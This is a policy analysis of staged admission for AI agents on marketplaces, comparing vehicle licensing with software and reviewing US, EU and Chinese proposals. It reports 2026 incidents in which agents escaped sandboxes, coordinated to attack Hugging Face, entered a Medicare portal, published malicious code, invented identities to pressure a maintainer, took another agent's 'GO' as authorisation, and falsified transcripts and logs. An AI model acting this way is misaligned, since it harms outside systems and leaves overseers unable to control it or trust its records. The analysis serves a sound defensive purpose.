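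Demotion, like caps, is less effective when copies of an agent share their discoveries, because removing one copy does not remove what it has already passed on. AISI saw this on a smaller scale when an agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. A marketplace that suspends a misbehaving agent should therefore also cancel any account or key the agent could have shared, and check other agents from the same provider for the same misbehavior.

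Copies of the same model do not always behave identically, though. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, and OpenAI quotes some that called it unethical in their written reasoning. A host that tested only one copy might have seen it refuse, then admitted a group in which most members would join the attack. Tests need to include many copies, run both alone and together.

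The circumstances that expose a fault can also reach many copies of an agent at once. The test contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident. On a marketplace, a shortage of gloves could similarly give thousands of agents an impossible task on the same morning. A pooled record from months when gloves were in stock would be of little use in predicting what the agents would do next.

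A registry that records each agent's provider and version is more valuable in a digital system, because the host can use it to demote every copy of an agent at once. A road authority can order a recall, but it can rarely stop every affected car within a minute.

### Faster than anyone can review

A safety driver in a test car watches one vehicle and can brake within seconds. Nobody could have watched the Hugging Face attack this way. It involved roughly 17,600 actions and lasted about two and a half days according to California's later complaint against OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is an average of almost five actions a minute. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would have taken one person about 147 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks.

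Even a good emergency response is slow compared with how fast agents act. AISI stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take about 150 more actions in those 30 minutes.

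Human approval of each action therefore works poorly against a fast agent, and automatic limits matter more. Knight Capital's staff, for example, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty server. But a digital host, unlike a road authority, can make the agent wait, as the two-hour cancellation window on the dental practice's small orders does.

The attempt to plant malicious code in AISI's exercise failed for much the same reason. The project accepted no outside code until a maintainer had approved it, so the agent had to persuade a person. AISI is cautious about this success because in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. The agent had created several fake identities to put pressure on the maintainer. Wikipedia's public comment on bots, or any gate that counts supporters, is much weaker if the applicant can invent supporters.

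### An operating domain with no edge

California can limit a robotaxi to certain streets because leaving them takes time and people can see it happen. An agent's operating domain has no physical boundary. It consists entirely of software and settings, which failed for different reasons in these incidents. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the software that formed the boundary had unknown flaws. Anthropic described a boundary in the prompt but did not enforce it in the network. AISI had set no technical limits on internet access and had given no specific instruction against using the internet to deceive people.

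This matters for the first stage of an admission scheme, which a host is likely to treat as closed. The purchasing agent starts by browsing and cannot yet buy or change anything. The agent on the Medicare portal began with very similar access, since researchers routinely use the portal to look up aggregate statistics. Permission to read public pages was enough for it to reach files that were not public.

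A marketplace should therefore build its browsing stage as though some visitors will attack it. It can keep account records on systems that the browsing pages cannot reach, and pay people to try to break in before it admits any agents. It should also suspend an agent's access automatically after a series of refused requests, because a person usually gives up at a locked page but the Medicare agent continued. Old systems need the most attention. The portal is one, and the Australian minister responsible for it has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform.

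Operators can help by giving the agent an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. It is now training models to stop or ask for clarification in such cases. The office manager could similarly tell the agent to report back if the usual gloves are out of stock. That instruction would not stop a determined agent from getting round its limits, but it would remove one reason to try.

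### A different agent after approval

Car makers also update software after approval, but the car keeps the same brakes, weight and top speed. An agent has no such physical limits on what a new version can do, and the 2026 reports contain unusually direct evidence of how much versions differ.

In AISI's exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The comparison is rough, since some runs had faulty instructions and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Anthropic also saw differences between its own models. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising in its reasoning that the systems were real, while a newer research model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

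The software around a model can matter even more than the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of hacking exercise. Giving a model the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. That is good for customers, but it makes certification harder, because removing or changing the software can undo the improvement without changing the model's name.

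A certificate for a model alone is therefore a poor basis for admission. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a risk rating should cover the model as its provider will deploy it, and that evaluators should revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures. This makes a change in an agent's instructions another ground for a marketplace to demote it.

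One clear safety benefit of easy updates is that a provider can correct a fault in every copy it runs on its own servers within hours of finding it, without waiting for owners to bring their cars to a garage.

### Instructions from strangers and from other agents

A vandal can alter a speed-limit sign, but the sign can't make a car drive to another city. An AI agent is easier to mislead than the car because it reads text to do its work, and any of that text may contain instructions. The simplest example is the dishonest glove listing, where the other party is a person.

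Instructions may also come from another agent. In AISI's exercise, an agent planted instructions where its reasoning suggested other AI systems would find and follow them. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had identified the action as unauthorised in its reasoning. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

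Hostile instructions weaken any tool that relies on past conduct. An agent may complete 299 orders without a problem because nobody tried to mislead it, and an attacker can wait until its spending limit has gone up. Certificates have the same weakness unless the tests behind them include determined attackers. Narrow permissions become more valuable, because a $50 cap applies no matter who wrote the instruction. The marketplace should also accept an approval only from the manager's own login, not from a seller's agent claiming that she has agreed.

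### Borders without a checkpoint

Drone operators usually deal with an aviation authority that controls the airspace they fly in. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June needed no permission from an Australian regulator, and the government learned of the entry only when OpenAI reported it. OpenAI discovered the entry in August and emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. The message took another five days to reach the Australian Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

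A published emergency contact on each side would have avoided some of that delay. Anthropic had a similar difficulty and was still trying to reach the third affected organisation when it published its report. The harder problem is that a victim may not know which country the agent came from. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could not say which model was behind it, and OpenAI did not publicly identify itself until 21 July. A wrong guess during those five days could have been harmful. Schneier suggests that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis.

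National permits are a weak way to control agents because an agent can act in a country where its provider has no office or permit. This makes the host's own admission checks more important. A foreign agent can avoid every customs post, but to buy gloves on the marketplace it must still send a request, which the marketplace can check.

### Records that nobody has to reconstruct

California's regulator had to rely on Cruise for the video of its crash. Software can produce a much fuller record, which helped investigators in 2026. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and estimated that the work would usually take days. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found all three of its incidents within a day of starting the review. For the outside investigation, Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's premises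 for six days (METR, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, whereas crash investigators have no such record of a driver's thoughts.

But an agent with access to its own record can falsify it. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators found were easy to spot, mostly because the agents were trying out the method. Agents also altered some activity logs, although the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts. A marketplace should therefore judge an agent by the marketplace's own order log, which the agent cannot edit, and place less trust in a log the provider submits.

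Records also prevent nothing until somebody reads them. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand the significance of this. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed.

The other great advantage of digital systems is that events can be replayed. OpenAI could rerun a test with different safeguards and apply its monitoring software to old transcripts, while a road authority cannot repeat a crash with one thing changed. OpenAI concluded that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the result may overstate the monitor's chance of catching something new, because OpenAI had also used the incident to improve the monitoring it applied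 in its review. The outside investigation did not examine whether the safeguards work, so this claim and the hundredfold reduction both rest on OpenAI's own tests.

### When reality looks like a test

Simulation is much cheaper for software than for cars. A marketplace could build a copy of its site with invented sellers and have an agent place 30,000 trial orders in about a day, far more than the dental practice will ever place.

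The earlier worry about such tests was that an agent may recognise one and behave unusually well. Anthropic's incidents show that an agent may also mistake a real system for a test. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the malicious package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computer's calendar showed the year as 2026. When automatic scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

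Designing a test to avoid one of these errors can make the other more likely. An agent may behave better than usual if the operator clearly labels every test, but if it has to guess, it may one day mistake a real shop for part of a test. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had stated which systems were part of the exercise. This suggests that an agent should always know which systems it may touch, whether or not it knows that it is in a test.

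### Caps, revocation and undoing the harm

Digital hosts can enforce caps exactly, which is probably their greatest advantage. Checkout software with a $50 cap can reject an order for $50.01 every time, whereas a speed limit relies on drivers to obey it. But the cap applies only to orders that go through the checkout, so it would not have helped against an agent that entered the marketplace's internal systems.

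A host can also revoke access from a distance, as Hugging Face did when it cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. But FedScoop notes that the attackers kept rebuilding their routes as defenders cut them off. Similarly, OpenAI staff cleared the agents' message board on the company's own network in early July without realising what it was, and the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents continued working against OpenAI's systems until 19 July.

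A host can block an agent from its own system, but only whoever runs the agent can stop it altogether. The marketplace therefore needs a way to contact the provider at any hour, and the provider needs a tested way to shut down every copy. These measures fail for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall a copy already on someone else's computer.

Some digital harm is easy to undo, such as a bad edit on Wikipedia or an order that the seller has not yet packed. The registry that hosted Claude's malicious package removed it automatically, but this didn't help the 15 systems that had already run it. The owner of a stolen password can only replace it, and a stolen customer list stays exposed. A host should classify actions by what it would take to repair their effects, so reading secrets should count as irreversible even though it changes nothing in the database.

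### How much do these incidents say about ordinary agents?

The AISI and Anthropic results do not establish a failure rate. AISI's agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), while Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006 (about 0.004%). AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, even though both sets of runs included Mythos 5. The gap mostly reflects the set-up. AISI gave every agent open internet access, whereas Anthropic searched all the runs in which a model could have got online for any reason.

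The conditions also differed from those of an ordinary task such as shopping. Except on the Medicare portal, the agents had instructions to attack something, and the developers' usual filters and monitors were off. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, which is only somewhat reassuring because victims do not always notice such intrusions.

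The Medicare incident is probably the most relevant one for a marketplace, even though it did the least harm. The agent's task was to look up facts, and it would not accept a refusal, which could happen on any website. Biometric Update counts it among incidents that occurred in testing, before the systems reached customers, and the public accounts give little detail about which safeguards were active, so it is hard to tell how likely an ordinary customer's agent would be to do the same.

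The incidents are much better evidence about whether barriers hold than about how often they fail. A single agent getting out is enough to disprove the claim that a stage is closed. Several of the best-equipped organisations in the field wrongly believed that their agents could not or would not reach outsiders. An ordinary marketplace has less expertise, so it should have less confidence in its own first stage.

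### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. The state also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

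No court has ruled on these allegations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to California, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though the court could count violations differently. That sum would be trivial for OpenAI, and an order to change how it tests its agents would matter far more.

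For hosts, the case may help settle whether a developer has duties towards systems that its agents were never supposed to enter. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a company cannot defend itself by saying its agent was unpredictable. If courts agree, developers will have a stronger financial reason to keep the first stage closed. But a judgment that takes years would do little for a seller who needs to stop an agent immediately.

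### Which tools carry over?

Most of the tools survive the move to software if the host finds a replacement for whatever physics contributed.

| Tool | What it relies on in airspace or on roads | Does this hold for software? | What would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Places have edges, and people can see a vehicle leave | No; settings and code form the only edge | Systems that block everything not expressly allowed, which the host regularly attacks to test |
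| Trial period | Each vehicle takes time to build and to gather miles | Only in part; copies gather records quickly but share faults | Tests of many copies together, and separate gates for customers and powers |
| Limit on fleet size | Every vehicle costs money | No; another copy costs very little | A combined limit for each provider and version |
| Human takeover | A person can see the danger and act in time | Rarely | Automatic stops, and enforced delays before actions that nobody can undo |
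| Approval of a vehicle type | The body and brakes stay the same after an update | No; a new prompt or tool can change conduct | Certificates for the whole agent, and a lower stage after significant changes |
| Licence plate | One plate belongs to one visible vehicle | Only for agents that sign their requests | Signed requests tied to a principal and provider, with the fewest permissions for unsigned traffic |
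| Accident reports | Crashes leave wreckage, victims and witnesses | Often not; a victim may notice nothing | Logs that the agent cannot edit, software that reads them, and emergency contacts |
| Suspension | The authorities can keep a vehicle off the road | In part; the host can shut an agent out but cannot stop it elsewhere | Revocation by the host, together with a shutdown that the provider has tested |
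| National permit | The authority controls the territory where the vehicle operates | No; a request can come from anywhere | Checks at the host's own entrance, whatever country the agent comes from |

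## What do governments require or propose?

The law may limit which agents a host can turn away, even if the host checks every agent before admitting it. Neither the United States nor the European Union yet licenses AI agents as California licenses driverless cars. Most existing rules apply to the companies that build large models or to particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring. The American proposal closest to an admission scheme, the AI AGENT Act, would register the providers of agents and require large platforms to admit those providers' agents.

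| Measure | Is it binding? | What it gates | Who decides | How an agent or company loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, United States | No, it is a bill | A provider's access to large platforms | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a certifier it recognises; platforms apply security standards | The FTC removes the provider, the platform refuses the agent, or the user withdraws consent |
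| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Sale and use of AI for listed purposes | Usually the provider, which assesses itself | Authorities restrict, withdraw or recall the system |
| EU AI Act, real-world tests | Yes, for companies that test this way | A trial before sale | A national authority | The authority suspends or ends the trial |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Probably not by themselves | Agents, through registration and digital identities | Chinese regulators | Probably under other laws |
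| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No agent; it sets duties for developers of the largest models | The developer, under state supervision | The state can seek fines but does not remove agents |
| Guidance from NIST, Singapore and national cyber agencies | No | Nothing | The organisation that uses the agent | The organisation withdraws its own agent's permissions |

### A right to send an agent

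US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for public comment on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. He is its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it in July. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

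The introduced bill, S. 5051, seems to keep the structure of the June draft. Both are 25 pages long, and the draft contains all the mechanisms that Davis Wright Tremaine describes in the bill, including registration, certification, removal and penalties counted per affected user. The draft's exact numbers are less settled. For example, its 14-day period for fixing security problems is in brackets, which usually means that the drafters have not decided.

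The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let users of a large online platform appoint an agent to shop, post content and manage their account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for outside agents, and any that connect an agent of their own would have to offer competing agents equivalent access. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which summarizes Warner's AI bills, counts businesses among the customers who need a choice of agents, so the dental practice could probably use this right on a marketplace of that size.

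In return for access, agents would have duties similar to those of a lawyer or financial adviser. An agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. The provider could not avoid these duties by having customers waive them.

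The duty of loyalty could affect how agents make money. An agent that earns a percentage of each sale, for example, has a reason to choose more expensive gloves. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, the draft would allow subscription fees, some advertising and possibly sales commissions, provided the agent does not put its own interests above the customer's.

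### Registration may come before anyone checks

A provider would have to register with the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the new interfaces. One reason Warner's office gives is Cambridge Analytica, which obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz app. A registry could make it harder for a malicious app to pose as a helpful agent.

The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft makes registration a condition of access but does not clearly require providers to wait for the evaluation. The FTC might add that requirement in its rules, since Warner's office describes certification as a way to speed up advance vetting.

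If access did begin with self-attestation, an agent could do a lot of business before anyone checked it. At three orders a week, the dental practice would place about 77 orders in 180 days, and 5,000 similar practices would place about 386,000. Those orders could be useful evidence of the agent's everyday mistakes, but the draft provides only for an evaluation of the registration. It also does not specify what happens if the evaluation goes badly, though FTC regulations could.

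The draft registers providers, whereas Warner's summary describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". A registry of agents could list each version and suspend only the faulty one. Under the draft, a provider's entry might stay the same through a dozen model updates, none of which would require a new evaluation.

A user who runs their own agent also counts as a provider. If the office manager downloaded a free model and connected it to the marketplace herself, she would have to register with the FTC. Self-attestation would be much easier for her than a full assessment, which is a reasonable argument for keeping self-attestation, at least for low-stakes agents.

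### What certification would prove

The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and regularly check whether agents meet them. These standards would have to be at least as strict as the bill's duties. A certificate in good standing would create a *rebuttable presumption* of compliance, so the FTC would assume the agent met its duties unless someone produced evidence that it had not.

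The presumption makes certified providers harder to penalise, which gives providers a reason to pay for certification. It also means that a careless certifier could do more harm than if its certificates had no legal effect. If the practice complained that its agent favoured a seller who paid commissions, it would have to overcome the presumption, and the provider would hold most of the evidence.

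To keep certifiers independent, the draft would bar any single provider or platform from owning or controlling one, or supplying most of its revenue. But a certifier with ten customers that each pay a tenth of its income would satisfy this rule while depending entirely on the companies it assesses. TRUSTe's failure to carry out its promised checks shows why this is a concern. The FTC could reduce the risk by testing a sample of certified agents itself and withdrawing recognition from certifiers whose agents often fail.

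Even a carefully issued certificate would cover the agent's legal duties, not its error rate, so a marketplace would still need its own records of wrong orders.

### Could a platform still use stages?

The phrase "on the same terms as a user" is hard to reconcile with staged admission. A new customer can usually place a $500 order on the first day, so an agent acting for that customer could claim the same right. If that claim succeeded, the marketplace might not be able to limit every new agent to browsing at first.

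Under the draft, a platform could set reasonable thresholds for the frequency, nature and volume of an agent's requests, and charge for use beyond them. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Fees and limits would have to be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a provider could ask the FTC to review them. The browsing stage's limit of 300 page requests an hour should therefore be fairly easy to defend. A fee to replace lost advertising income would be harder to justify, because that loss is not obviously a cost of providing access.

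Spending caps are a less certain case. A platform could also set security and privacy standards, but only where they are reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or to user data. A mistaken order, such as forty boxes of gloves in the wrong size, threatens neither, although the seller has to take the gloves back. A court might accept a $50 cap as proportional to the risk, or it might find that the cap denies agents the same terms as users.

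The clearest legal basis for stages would be the FTC's power under the draft to set specialised terms for particular commercial settings, including the scope of an agent's access, in view of the risks to privacy, financial security and personal safety. For online shopping, the FTC could authorise small orders first and larger ones after a period without serious complaints. For personal finance, it could let agents read balances but require the customer to approve each transfer. The draft does not require the FTC to set such terms, so a new agent might receive full access if the agency did nothing.

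The office manager could still set limits herself. The draft defines a qualifying agent as one whose authority is "scope-limited, and revocable", so a customer who wants a $50 cap could include it in the delegation. Users could create their own stages this way, but a platform would have less freedom to protect sellers from those users' agents.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, as Comet does. A provider that disliked registration might use that method to gain access without it. The bill would let a platform refuse unregistered agents, but the platform would first have to recognise them.

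### Refusal and removal

A platform could deny or revoke an agent's access if the agent's provider had not registered, if the user had withdrawn consent, or if the agent had repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's published security and privacy standards, but it would then have to report the refusal to the FTC and explain it to the provider.

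The provider would then have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that figure in brackets. The platform could keep the agent out until the provider showed that it met the standards. On appeal, the FTC could order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own information did not support it. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, whereas a company can get a hearing within weeks if California suspends its driverless permit without notice.

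Under this procedure, Amazon could not have kept Meta's agent Muse out over its handling of customers' credentials without explaining to the FTC and Meta how the agent broke a standard that Amazon had already published. The FTC would also have published the report, with personal and commercially sensitive information removed, so outsiders could better judge whether security was the real reason. This seems to be one of the strongest parts of the proposal, because it makes a platform justify excluding an agent without forcing it to admit one it considers dangerous while the dispute continues.

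The FTC itself could remove a provider that violated the duties or offered an agent that did. All of that provider's agents would then lose their right to use the new interfaces, including those that had complied with the duties. The draft does not list intermediate measures, such as a lower spending limit or the suspension of one version, though the FTC might be able to add them by regulation. Otherwise it could lack middle options, as California did with Cruise.

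Fines could be more flexible. The maximum penalty for violating this kind of rule is over $50,000 per violation, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. If a faulty agent breached its duties to 5,000 practices, the maximum would exceed $250 million. Actual penalties would probably be much lower, but even a small share of that would matter to most providers.

### Can anyone verify an agent's loyalty?

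Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that the technology to govern agents as the draft bill specifies does not yet exist. Goodman says that enforcement would require reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to stop it, and better security than is now available. An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable explanation of its behaviour. When several agents interact, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible.

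This objection is more convincing about an agent's reasons than about its actions. The draft requires real-time records of what the agent did, and ordinary software can record that an agent searched for gloves at noon and placed an order a minute later. The marketplace already keeps such a log for its own site. It is harder to show that the agent chose a $45 box over a $30 one because of a hidden commission and not because it misread the size. Goodman similarly argues that customers seldom state how they weigh price, quality, ethics and status, so an agent's honest but mistaken guess can look like disloyalty.

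An agent or provider may also keep a false record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The draft gives the user, but not the platform or the seller, a right to see the records, and it lets the user tell the agent to delete them. Deletion protects privacy but could remove evidence that a seller needs. A better rule might keep a minimal record of each transaction for a fixed period, without the user's searches or messages.

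Warner's bill gives NIST 180 days after enactment to identify technical standards, or publish its own if none exist. The standards would cover limited and revocable delegation, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of revocation, and records that others can audit. For a single agent, much of this could build on the signed tokens that South and colleagues describe. The deadline looks very ambitious for agents that delegate across companies, since in April *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard for such delegation. NIST's current identity project also starts with agents inside enterprises, not the outside agents that the bill would admit to large platforms.

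Goodman does not think these gaps are fatal, because a law can push an industry to develop missing technology if the government has enough expertise and money to support the work. But the draft would take effect one year after enactment even if the FTC had not finished its regulations, so platforms might have a duty to admit agents before anyone had settled how to verify them. It would be safer to start the duty for each type of platform only after a suitable standard exists.

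The FTC's independence is another concern. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume more independence than the FTC now has. A president could pressure the agency to delay one provider's registration or ignore another's violations. Published reasons for its decisions and quick access to the courts would help, but neither would fully replace an independent regulator.

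### Mistakes and attacks that the bill leaves open

The draft bill does not say when an agent legally binds its user, or how to divide the loss from an agent's mistake among the customer, seller, platform and provider. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a customer who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The agent followed an ambiguous instruction, and the hotel may have had no reason to doubt the booking.

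An interagency working group would develop proposals to prevent agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes from harming businesses and the government. That is a start, but a marketplace would have to admit agents without knowing whether its sellers could recover their losses. Insurance that pays sellers first would help them more.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that mandatory interfaces could also give attackers another route into a platform. Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day that OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and he cited the incident in support of his wider package. The act would probably not have prevented that attack, because those agents were not shopping or managing accounts for a customer and would have ignored the mandatory interface.

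Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act addresses the problem more directly. It would require tests led by the National Security Agency (NSA) before the most advanced models are released, and create a public registry of those models. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says the tests would take place in a secure environment. The tests could reveal a dangerous model before customers get it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Requiring tests before release would not prevent a similar accident unless the law also set standards for tests at the developer's premises.

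### Europe regulates the use

The EU's AI Act covers most AI agents because its definition of an AI system includes software that acts with some autonomy and affects its surroundings. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the duties it imposes depend mainly on what the system is for.

The strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide whether a person is creditworthy. These duties would not normally apply to a glove-buying agent, even if it had a large budget and no spending cap. An agent that evaluates applications for consumer loans would be high-risk even if a person approved every loan. The high-risk category reflects concern about people's rights and safety, which makes the Act a poor guide to how much access an agent should have on a marketplace.

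The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, keep technical documents, make the system record its activity, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside assessment. Authorities can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. For a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

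Amendments in 2026 postponed most of these duties. Systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, must comply from 2 August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider of a shopping agent built on someone else's model does not automatically take on those duties.

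The Act has a rule for updates that an admission scheme could copy. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A provider can avoid reassessment for planned changes by describing them in advance. An agent's provider, for example, might specify a range of permitted tools and models. This is more practical than fully retesting the agent after every update, but a provider that describes the range too broadly could exempt almost any change.

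### European trials before release

The AI Act also provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, which are programmes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. These are legal arrangements, unlike the sandboxes that isolate an agent's computer, and may include tests with real people. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and at the end the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act for mistakes during the programme, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

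Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. A national authority must approve the plan, and in some countries approval is automatic if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The trial can normally last six months and can be extended once by another six. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can suspend or end the trial.

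These conditions resemble those of an early stage in an admission scheme. They limit the trial's length, keep its effects reversible and give a named person the power to stop it. But the next step is release to the whole market, not another set of limited permissions. Consent is also difficult to obtain in a shared digital system. A dental practice can agree to test an agent, but thousands of sellers might receive its messages and orders without having agreed to the test.

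The Act gives the host little role because it mainly regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The marketplace that the practice's agent visits is usually neither. The Act therefore gives it no approval to grant and no certificate designed for its purposes, so it has to rely on its own terms and software.

Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision, or enforcement after the fact, fails. The incidents of 2026 partly support them, since the Australian government learned of the entry into its Medicare portal 12 weeks after it happened. But later reviews found incidents that nobody had noticed at the time, including all three of Anthropic's. This suggests that retrospective supervision can improve the next version of a system, but that irreversible harm has to be prevented by automatic limits set in advance.

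### China's three classes of decision

China's Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents, dated 8 May 2026, come closer to grading what agents may do. They divide decisions into three classes and call for tiers of oversight, a registration platform and digital identities for agents. Under such a scheme, the purchasing agent could reorder paper without asking but would need the office manager's permission to buy on credit.

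Commentators disagree about whether the Opinions became binding on 15 July. Their form suggests that they did not create enforceable duties by themselves. Chinese authorities normally use "opinions" to set policy and guide officials, and put detailed legal duties in laws, regulations or formal ministry rules. China's Administrative Penalty Law does not allow documents that rank below these to create penalties. Officials may still follow the Opinions closely, and companies that depend on official goodwill have good reason to do the same. A company could also lose access for breaking existing laws on data or cybersecurity.

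The registration platform and digital identities may matter more than the date. Providers could need them in practice to do business well before any law requires them. They could also help a host trace an agent to its provider. But a central identity system could let the state see in detail what people's agents do. South and colleagues identified the same privacy problem for identity providers, on a much smaller scale.

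### Rules for developers and advice for users

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of the most powerful models. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It must also register with the state, but its agents do not have to. A small company that builds a shopping agent on another company's model would not have to register, even if millions of people used the agent. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

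The incident reports could still help hosts indirectly. If a developer discovers that its model ignores refusals, the state might learn of it before marketplaces do. But the law addresses catastrophic harm, so developers would not have to report thousands of wrong glove orders.

Several governments have issued guidance instead of imposing new duties. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data in advance, make named people accountable, and require human approval at important points. It also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them after release. This is close to staged admission, but the organisation using the agent sets the stages, so the approach protects outsiders only if that organisation considers their interests.

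Six national cyber agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026, and British regulators issued a letter on personal AI agents on 16 November. Neither document can create a licence for agents. A regulator's letter can still influence companies by showing how the regulator is likely to apply existing law, and a court may consider official guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

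Hosts can also make guidance binding through their own terms. A marketplace could refuse agents whose providers have no emergency contact or cannot revoke an agent's access quickly. If the AI AGENT Act became law, a large marketplace would have to publish such security terms, apply them equally to its own agent, and be ready to defend them before the FTC.

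## Who could be shut out, and who should decide?

A host that writes security terms for agents can use those terms against its competitors. Suppose the marketplace requires every purchasing agent to pass a $50,000 security review. The rule might keep out an agent that leaks passwords, but it would also protect the marketplace's own shopping assistant from small rivals that cannot afford the review.

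### The case for a right to send an agent

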